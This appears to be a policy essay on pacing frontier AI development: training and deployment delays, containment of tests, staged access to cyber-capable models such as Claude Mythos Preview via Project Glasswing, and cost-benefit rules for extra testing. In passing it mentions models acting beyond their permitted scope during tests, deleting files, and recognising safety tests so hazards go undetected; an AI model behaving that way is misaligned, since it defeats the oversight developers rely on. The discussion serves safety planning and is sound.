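| Measure | What has to come first | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks | Better security for weights and better alignment | Creating the model |
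| Full internal deployment of one frontier model delayed | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Unrestricted use by staff |
| 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier" | Two weeks in which to examine the model | Using it to make later models more capable |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Better misuse filters | Public access |

The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out.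 Other research also continued, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a modelled delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. But of the four measures, only this one takes effect before there are new weights to steal.

The delay to internal deployment limited use of the model but did not end it. That is a sensible compromise, because Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview through monitored use by staff. A small group can gather such evidence before the rest of the company gets access.

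The 14-day wait applies only to research on improving the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic is treating the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

In Heron's overlapped schedule, training ends on day 135, so a 14-day wait would keep the model out of capabilities research until day 149, when the outside testers report. But Heron's staff start using an unfinished version on day 112. If the wait covers only the finished model, they can use an unfinished version for the same research for 23 days before training ends.

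annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close this gap. The developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor, and could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

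If Heron's developer filed a checkpoint on day 111, a ten-day wait would mean staff could start using Heron on day 121 instead of day 112. This would delay general release by nine days if partners had to wait until staff had used Heron for 30 days, but otherwise would not delay it. Under the same condition, a 90-day wait would delay general release by 89 days. Patel's rule would not delay the release on day 187, but would keep Heron from helping to build its successor until day 277.

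Anthropic chose all of its measures itself and can drop them. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls "employee-like access", which should make it easier to check whether the company keeps its commitments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer's training pauses that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

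### What has to come before an overlapped test

A developer that wants to test a model while training continues should first be able to contain it. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and one mistake was enough to defeat it. The environment should have no internet access by default. Testers should check its isolation before each evaluation, and a separate monitor should watch the run live. The developer also needs a rule that any contact with a system outside the exercise halts the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether the activity they saw was serious enough to stop a test. If a test needs the internet, testers should run it only if they can reliably detect and halt actions outside its scope. Otherwise they may have to accept a less realistic test.

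Security has to be in place even earlier, before pretraining produces weights worth stealing. At that point the developer has only unreliable forecasts of the model's capabilities, so it should protect the weights as if the model will be more capable than expected.

The developer should also require internal approval for each new use of a model, even a prototype it never plans to sell. Approval for a contained test should not automatically cover daily work by staff, and approval for daily work should not cover building the model's successor. Whoever gives approval should not be responsible for meeting the release date, much as the FDA stayed separate from Operation Warp Speed. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

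These conditions don't have to lengthen the schedule if the work starts early enough. Heron's developer could secure its computers before day 0 and prepare its test environments before the first checkpoint tests on day 60. If either is not ready in time, the developer should delay the training or the tests, as Anthropic did in November.

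## How can access be widened in stages while testing continues?

A developer that can contain its model and has approved it for outside use still has to choose who gets it first. Staged access means opening a model to successively larger groups, with conditions for each expansion. For this to work as a trial, the developer must decide before the first group starts who may join, what they may do, what staff will measure, and which results would justify admitting the next group or returning to an earlier stage. In recent AI launches, developers have usually been clear about who may join but much vaguer about which results would change the plan.

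OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several convincing paragraphs from a short prompt. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied whether software could detect the model's writing. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so each stage gave the public a more capable model, and OpenAI could not have taken it back. Two Brown University students published their own copy of the full-size model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

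### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged access by user in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Cisco, Apple, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and to run practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

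By then, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had reached that line five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

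Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives 97 confirmed fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

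Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding them, since the software industry normally waits up to 90 days before publishing a flaw so that attackers cannot use it before it is patched. Many of the reports were also recent. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already fixed, it understates how long patching takes.

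The update came 45 days after the launch, and Heron's partners also get 45 days. A restricted stage helps defenders only if they install their fixes before attackers get similar tools, so its length should depend on progress on those fixes as well as a set number of days.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first, and that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company said general release would have to wait for "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5, with extra safeguards, later that month. Neither update set a level the safeguards had to reach, so readers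 could not judge whether the company had met its condition or relaxed it.

The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. Anthropic has not opened Mythos Preview itself to the public. Glasswing ran as a separate programme for six months, until 6 October, when the company began moving its members into one of three access tiers for security professionals.

### The leak

The restriction failed on its first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got in by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later.

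Members of the group used the model for harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its systems. The company was lucky that the people who gained access used it this way. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American government networks. A developer running a restricted stage should monitor who is using the model as closely as it monitors what they find.

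### Later launches

Anthropic released the same weights to two audiences at once, as Fable and Mythos. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide, explains that Fable 5.1 refuses risky requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model. Apart from an interruption in June, when the US government suspended access to both models, this arrangement has let the public use most of the model's abilities without waiting for the riskiest ones to become safe. It also gives Anthropic evidence about ordinary use that Glasswing could not provide. The drawback is that the filters become the main barrier to misuse, since anyone with an account can attack them, whereas an outsider had to break into Glasswing before misusing Mythos Preview.

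OpenAI used a much shorter restricted stage for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it opened the model to a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026). The government approved access "customer by customer", according to a memo by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Quartz quotes. This was the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. That is long enough to learn whether the product works in other companies' systems, but it gives partners little time to fix the problems they find.

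In November, Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Customers kept the models they already had, and the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). In August, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

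The pause will end when Anthropic's misuse filters are good enough. That is a better exit condition than a date because it addresses the reason for the pause. But Anthropic, which loses sales during the pause, also decides what "good enough" means. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants a similar condition in law, so that companies could not freely train or deploy models above set levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

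### Utah's acne pilot

Utah began a much smaller trial with more explicit conditions on 5 October 2026. The state is letting software from the start-up Nolla Health prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. An adult patient answers questions and scans their face, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After the 500th patient, a physician reviews only a sample of cases.

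Accounts of the Utah pilot differ on how prescriptions are checked. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes weekly checks of a sample in the last stage. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) cites a company post that describes monthly checks of 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician. The post also says that two physicians, not one, approve each of the first prescriptions.

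According to the same post, the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before 28 December. To move on, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

The agreement target is good at catching gross errors. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, physicians can disagree with at most five. An AI that they would overrule 10% of the time has only about a 6% chance of passing. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier cases, but an AI with a true rate of exactly 96% would still fail about 21% of the time by chance. The adverse-event condition is weaker because 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare reaction, although doctors already have decades of experience with these treatments. If the AI wrote ten bad prescriptions in a month,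 a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all of them.

The state has kept some leverage too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, does not endorse the product and forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The head of the state's AI office told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla must also send monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. But Utah can waive only its own laws, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the software also needs federal review as a medical device.

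Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, went less smoothly. It let an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". For the acne pilot, the state included board members while still designing the programme.

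Frontier models are harder to stage in this way. Physicians can judge an acne prescription in minutes, and the AI can only choose treatments from its list. A frontier model might take thousands of steps on one task, in a field where experts disagree about what is dangerous. People also have more reason to trick a frontier model than an acne app. A frontier developer could still copy the minimum durations, numerical targets and outside approval.

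### A stage plan for Heron

Suppose tests show that Heron can find and exploit serious software flaws. Its developer plans to offer a full version to vetted defenders and a filtered version to everyone else. The developer makes partners wait for access until the outside testers report on day 149. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Who | What they may do | Days | What must happen before access widens |
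|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 makers of widely used software; 400 named people | Use the full version on isolated copies of their own software | 149–170 | Staff trace every session to a named person and find no attack on an outside system |
| 2 | 200 organisations, including hospitals, utilities and small open-source projects; 4,000 people | The same, with up to 50 agents at once per organisation | 170–198 | Fixes exist for 80% of the critical flaws from stage 1 |
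| 3 | 20,000 ordinary customers, drawn by lot | Use the filtered version for up to two hours a day | 170–198 | Filters stop 99% of 1,000 new attack requests and block under 1% of ordinary coding requests |
| 4 | 1 million customers, drawn by lot | Use the filtered version with normal limits | 198–212 | Staff review every serious alert within a day, and no stopping rule is in force |
| 5 | Everyone | Use the filtered version; vetted defenders keep the full one | From 212 | |

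Stages 2 and 3 can overlap because they test different things. Defenders' use shows how many flaws Heron finds and how quickly people can fix them, while ordinary customers' use shows how well the filters handle everyday work. Both stages have to succeed before stage 4. The developer waits for fixes before widening public access because, if the filters fail, attackers will probably find the same flaws with Heron that its partners did.

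General release comes on day 212, 25 days later than in the overlapped schedule but 127 days earlier than in the queue. Repairs are the most likely cause of further delay. Large companies might fix 80% of their critical flaws in time, but if volunteers worked at the pace of Glasswing's open-source projects, stage 4 could be months late. The developer could shorten that delay by paying people to write and test patches.

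The developer should also fix its stopping rules before day 149, so that nobody has to invent them during an emergency.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone who is not on the list uses the full version | Cancel the access they used within an hour, and suspend the full version for everyone if staff cannot explain the breach within a day |
| Heron attacks a system outside its permitted scope | Stop all its agents and return to stage 1 until staff have found and fixed the cause |
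| A trick gets past the filters in more than one attempt in ten | Send all cybersecurity requests from the public to an older model within four hours |
| Maintainers have more than 30 days' worth of critical flaws waiting | Admit no new defenders and slow the search for new flaws |

The last response lets existing defenders keep access, because they could use Heron to write the patches. For the other three, any member of the on-call safety team should be able to trigger the response alone. Restarting should require approval from someone with no responsibility for the release date.

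### What the stages can miss

Partners are a poor guide to how the public will behave. They tend to be skilled, well supervised and on the developer's side, so months of good results from them may be little help in predicting how a teenager or a criminal would use Heron. Similarly, the vaccine roll-out began with old people, so it provided little early evidence about side effects in young men. Choosing customers by lot helps, because the sample should include most kinds of ordinary user, but it does not deal with attackers. A criminal who finds a way past the filters in stage 3 has good reason to keep it secret until Heron has more users and looser limits. The developer therefore needs to pay skilled outsiders to attack the filters at every stage, and should not treat a month without incidents as evidence that no attack exists.

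Small groups also miss rare harms. If Heron seriously harms one user in 10,000, the 400 people in stage 1 have about a 4% chance of including a case, while the 20,000 in stage 3 have about an 86% chance. Staging still limits the damage, even when it gives no warning. At that rate, stage 3 would harm about two people, while a launch to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000 if nobody stopped it in time. Staging helps less when one user can harm many others. A single customer could use Heron to shut down a hospital, so a small group is safe only if the developer also limits what each member can do.

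One objection is that the choice of partners is unfair. Glasswing gave some of the world's richest technology companies free use of an unusually powerful model, and several of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic. Companies left out had to defend themselves with weaker tools. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own restricted launch, writing in a blog post that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

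Starting with large software makers makes sense because one fix to a popular operating system protects everyone who installs it. The same reasoning supports choosing partners by how many people their software protects, and a small open-source project can score very highly on that measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the federal government's trusted-partner scheme for having no public criteria, and proposes that the standards agency NIST publish some based on what an organisation does. Developers could also publish their own criteria and tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

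Stages offer much less protection if the developer plans to publish the weights. The developer could run the first four stages on its own servers, but after publication users could remove the filters, and no stopping rule could bring the copies back. The developer would therefore need to show that the full version was safe enough for everyone to use without filters. A model that fails this test might still be suitable for release through the developer's servers.

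Keeping the weights closed gives defenders only limited time. In its June post, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the head start Glasswing gave defenders will end between December 2026 and June 2027.

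## When does the cost of delay exceed the cost of a missed hazard?

Heron's developer could add more testing at any stage of its plan, but for each extra day, people who would have used Heron to write software or fix security flaws must use an older model. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra testing is likely to prevent.

### A simple rule

Suppose the developer is considering *t* more days of testing. Let *p* be the chance that Heron has a serious hazard nobody has found, *d* the chance that the extra days reveal it, and *r* the share of the harm that the developer can then avoid. *L* is the loss, with deaths and injuries valued in money, if Heron goes out with the hazard undetected. *B* is the benefit to society of each day of release. More testing is worth its delay when

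*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *B* × *t*

The left side is the harm the developer can expect to prevent, and the right side is the benefit everyone gives up by waiting.

Suppose *p* = 2%, *d* = 0.4, *r* = 0.9, *B* = $50 million and *t* = 30. The wait costs $1.5 billion. Multiplying *p*, *d* and *r* gives 0.0072, so the testing prevents 0.72% of the loss on average. Dividing $1.5 billion by 0.0072 gives a break-even loss of about $208 billion. On these numbers, the developer should keep testing if the hazard would do more damage than that, and otherwise release Heron.

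Staged access that keeps 60% of the benefit during the 30 days cuts the cost of waiting to $600 million and the break-even loss to about $83 billion. That figure excludes harm during the staged period. If a third of the avoidable harm happens before anyone finds the hazard, *r* drops to 0.6 and the break-even loss rises to $125 billion. But real use can also reveal hazards that tests miss. If it raises *d* to 0.6, the break-even loss returns to about $83 billion.

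### The unknown inputs

All of these numbers are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest as they were in the first example, without staged access.

| Change | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $208 billion |
| Chance of a hidden hazard is 0.2% | $2.1 trillion |
| Chance of a hidden hazard is 10% | $42 billion |
| Testers have a 10% chance of finding it | $833 billion |
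| Testers have an 80% chance of finding it | $104 billion |
| Developer can avoid only 30% of the harm | $625 billion |
| Release is worth $5 million a day | $21 billion |
| Release is worth $500 million a day | $2.1 trillion |

Errors in *p*, *d* and *B* can also compound. If each is wrong by a factor of two, and all three errors push the break-even loss in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as $26 billion or as high as $1.7 trillion.

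The daily benefit is easy to overstate, because it should include only what Heron adds to existing models during the delay. The chance of finding the hazard, *d*, depends on the hazard. Thirty days may be enough to discover that Heron deletes files, but if Heron recognises every test of serious wrongdoing, *d* is close to zero for that hazard, and the developer should work on a better test or stronger monitoring instead.

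For the worst outcomes, the decision depends almost entirely on two probabilities that nobody has measured: the chance of the catastrophe and the chance that testers find the problem. If someone puts the loss from a catastrophe at $1 quadrillion, a one-in-100,000 chance of it is enough to justify the 30-day delay, provided the testers have a 40% chance of finding the problem.

Each further month of testing is also harder to justify than the last. If the testers find nothing in 30 days, the chance that Heron has the hazard falls from 2% to 1.2%. Even if they are just as likely to find an existing hazard in the second month as in the first, the break-even loss for the second month is $344 billion. A shorter test may also be better than a long one that only breaks even. Suppose the loss is exactly $208 billion, so that the 30-day test breaks even, and the testers have the same chance each day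 of finding a hazard they haven't yet found. The first 14 days then prevent about $95 million more harm than they cost, and the remaining 16 days cost about $95 million more than the harm they prevent.

### The two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators face the same tradeoff. They can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). By convention, trials limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, but they are often just large enough to limit the chance of a Type II error to 20%.

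Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance of approving a useless drug regulators would accept if they minimised the total expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9% to 27.8%, but for prostate cancer it was only 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual standard.

The working paper behind that article, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes. Rejecting a drug that works counts as a loss equal to that score for each patient. Approving a useless drug counts as a loss of 0.07 per patient, the score for the side effects of medical treatment in general. Larger trials lead to fewer mistakes but take longer, so each additional person per group adds a small loss for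 everyone who is waiting. At the paper's rate, a trial with 1,000 people per group loses 4% of the value of an effective drug. The paper assumes that half of the drugs in trials work and finds the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected loss. The results below are from the working paper, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

| Disease | Severity | People per trial group | Best limit on approving a useless drug |
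|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing out on an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, so the best trial is small and lenient. For a patient with prostate cancer, who already has good treatments, taking a useless drug is slightly worse than missing out on an effective one.

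An AI regulator could use the same method but should be careful about being as lenient. A useless cancer drug mainly harms the people who take it, and the calculation assumes that the harm to each of them is modest. A hazard in Heron could hurt people who have never used it. The argument for leniency with pancreatic cancer drugs applies best to AI where the need is urgent and the harm is easy to contain, as when vetted defenders use a model to search isolated copies of their own software.

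The rule for Heron also leaves out false alarms, in which testers flag a safe model as hazardous. If this happens 10% of the time and each false alarm adds another 30 days of delay, the expected cost of testing rises by about $147 million, and the break-even loss rises from $208 billion to $229 billion. The break-even loss would be much higher if a regulator held up most safe models.

### What faster vaccines were worth

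The daily benefit of release was far larger for COVID-19 vaccines than the figure assumed for Heron. Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated that capacity to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or more than $5,800 a course. Pfizer's first American contract set a price of about $20 a dose. Investing in capacity for another billion courses a year could end the global vaccination campaign more than four months sooner.

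In slides from March 2021, the team estimated that the pandemic was causing about 300,000 deaths and $500 billion of lost world output a month. The lost output alone is nearly $17 billion a day, more than 300 times Heron's $50 million. With the same *p*, *d* and *r* as before, 30 more days of testing would have been worthwhile only if a hidden hazard in the vaccine could have cost more than $69 trillion. *Quantifying the economic gains associated with COVID-19 vaccination in the Canadian population* cites an estimate that a six-month delay in access to vaccines would have cost Canada $156 billion, or 12.5% of its GDP.

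The $69 trillion figure assumes that approving a vaccine a month later would have ended the pandemic a month later. The cost of waiting was probably lower, because factories could keep making doses during the extra tests and ship the stockpile on approval. AI developers benefit less from building early, because a data centre can run other work while Heron's release is delayed but cannot stockpile a month of answers for Heron's customers.

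The COVID-19 pandemic also suggests how much a missed hazard could cost. At $500 billion a month, it destroyed $208 billion of output roughly every 12 or 13 days. A chance of only about 1 in 2,400 that Heron would help someone start a pandemic costing $10 trillion, or 20 months at that rate, would be enough to justify the 30-day delay. A fault that corrupted some companies' files would be unlikely to justify it. The developer may therefore want to hold back Heron's biology abilities for longer than its ordinary coding abilities.

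### Releases that cannot be undone

The loss depends on how quickly the developer can stop the harm after release. Suppose a hazard costs $10 billion a day and Heron's users discover it on the fifth day. If Heron runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off that day, and the loss is about $50 billion. If the weights are public and the harm continues for a month, the loss is $300 billion. The extra testing breaks even at a loss of $208 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the weights are public.

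Waiting also has value when a release cannot be reversed, because a developer that waits can still release later. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $600 billion in harm. Releasing it now would be worth $30 billion on average. If a test could show whether the model was safe, at a cost of $10 billion in lost time, waiting would be worth $80 billion, since the developer would release the model only if it was safe. But if the developer could withdraw a harmful model after only 5% of the harm had occurred, releasing it now would be worth $87 billion, slightly more than waiting.

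### Learning before or after release

Waiting is valuable only if someone learns something in the meantime. Economists who model AI release reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about how that learning happens.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors could not then switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, people gradually become more confident that none will. In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption later.

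In the numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. A disaster causes damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower with faster growth because damage in the model grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

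These timescales depend heavily on the assumption that people learn at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the example, 20 years without a disaster lowers the perceived risk from 20% to about 8%, while 30 days lowers it only to 19.93%. A month of waiting would have about a 0.4% chance of revealing a coming disaster, compared with the 40% assumed for Heron's month of testing. The model is therefore a better guide to how fast schools or hospitals should adopt AI than to how long a developer should test one model.

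Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms show up only when people use the technology. There are two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, costs 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If society can learn from use and reverse its decision, it should adopt AI everywhere at once as long as the chance is below about 39%, because a bad first period is an acceptable price for finding out. (The draft's printed formulas contain slips, so these figures come from its payoff equations.)

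If adoption is irreversible, the best policy in the same model is to start with only part of the economy. With a 20% chance of harm, society should start with about 69% of the economy instead of all of it. With a 26% chance, it should start with about 47%, although without learning it would not start at all.

Developers can learn about frontier models from both laboratory tests and actual use. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether Heron can break into a computer, so releasing it to learn this would be reckless. But laboratory tests can't show how Heron will affect students who use it for years. In Gans's example, AI may make students harder to assess and less motivated at first, but also give them new ways to learn. A developer should do the laboratory work before release and use staged access for questions that only use can answer, as long as it can still reverse the release.

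### Why developers wait too little

The rule includes benefits and harms to everyone, but a developer mostly considers its own. Suppose a hazard in Heron would cost $500 billion. Thirty more days of testing would prevent $3.6 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1.5 billion, so the public would want the developer to wait. If the developer earns $20 million a day from Heron and could lose at most $20 billion in a disaster, waiting costs it $600 million and reduces its expected loss by only $144 million, which gives it a strong financial reason to release.

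Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion for whole industries. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order, because a use that is very harmful to society can be profitable for the firm. A tax on each use could correct this if the government knew the right rate for every sector. If it doesn't, they suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a better record.

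Making developers pay for the harm they cause seems simpler, but it works only if they don't greatly underestimate the risk. If Heron's developer had to pay the whole $500 billion but put the chance of a hazard at 0.2% instead of 2%, it would expect another month of testing to save it only $360 million, so it would still release Heron without that testing.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) centers on this disagreement about risk. It assumes that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. A tax set in advance could offset the optimism, but it would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be worried. Under the best policy in the model, the regulator first either allows release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to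 approve or withdraw the product. The first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that required testing or approval was not enough by itself and recommended combining testing with liability.

The trial in this model works much like staged access. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem, but each additional participant adds less to that chance. If a million users would be certain to reveal the problem, then under one setting of the model 250,000 users would have a 50% chance of revealing it and 10,000 users would have a 10% chance. The developer would choose a larger trial than is best for society, because the developer ignores most of the harm to people outside the trial.

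The result depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that the regulator can undo the release, so the result does not cover open weights. The second is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This makes small trials fairly safe, but a single user of a powerful hacking model could do enormous damage. The third is that the regulator is right about the risks, since the paper measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. A real regulator might know less than the developer, or be too cautious after a scandal. The paper makes a good case for giving the decision to someone other than the developer, but a weaker one for trusting any particular regulator to make it well.

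### What rivals change

The example so far assumes that Heron has no competitors. If a rival is about to release a similar model, delaying Heron prevents less harm and costs the public less, because attackers and customers can both use the rival's model instead. Suppose the rival's model would cause 75% of the harm anyway and give Heron's customers 70% of the benefit they are waiting for. The 30-day delay then costs the public $450 million, and the break-even loss is $250 billion, not much higher than the original $208 billion.

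The developer is worse off, because it loses 30 days of sales and perhaps some customers for good, while most of the danger remains. How much remains depends on the hazard. If many models can help with a biological weapon, holding back one of them achieves little. If the hazard is a fault specific to Heron, such as a tendency to delete files, a rival's release does not reproduce it, and fixing it before release is worth nearly as much as it would be without competition.

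When the possible loss is large, the public gains more if both companies delay. With a $500 billion hazard, the net gain is $450 million if only Heron delays. If its rival waits too, the public gives up the early benefit but avoids the harm, and the net gain rises to $2.1 billion. Each company would still profit from breaking an agreement to wait, so somebody has to enforce it.

Rivals can also reduce the benefit of a restricted release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release with one that gives the new model to defenders first. When both sides have the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but changes defenders' welfare very little. The gap between the two sides' models matters more. A defenders-first release keeps attackers one generation behind, which gives defenders time to repair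 their systems. If a rival sells attackers an equally good model, the gap closes, and the first developer gains little by withholding its own model any longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how far delays would postpone dangerous AI. It estimates two to three days for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from a recurring wait before each new model can help with AI research. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would push back the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. All of these estimates are medians of very wide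 ranges.

The two to three days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic gains by using the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal. That gain could make the six weeks well worth it even if they do almost nothing to slow the field.

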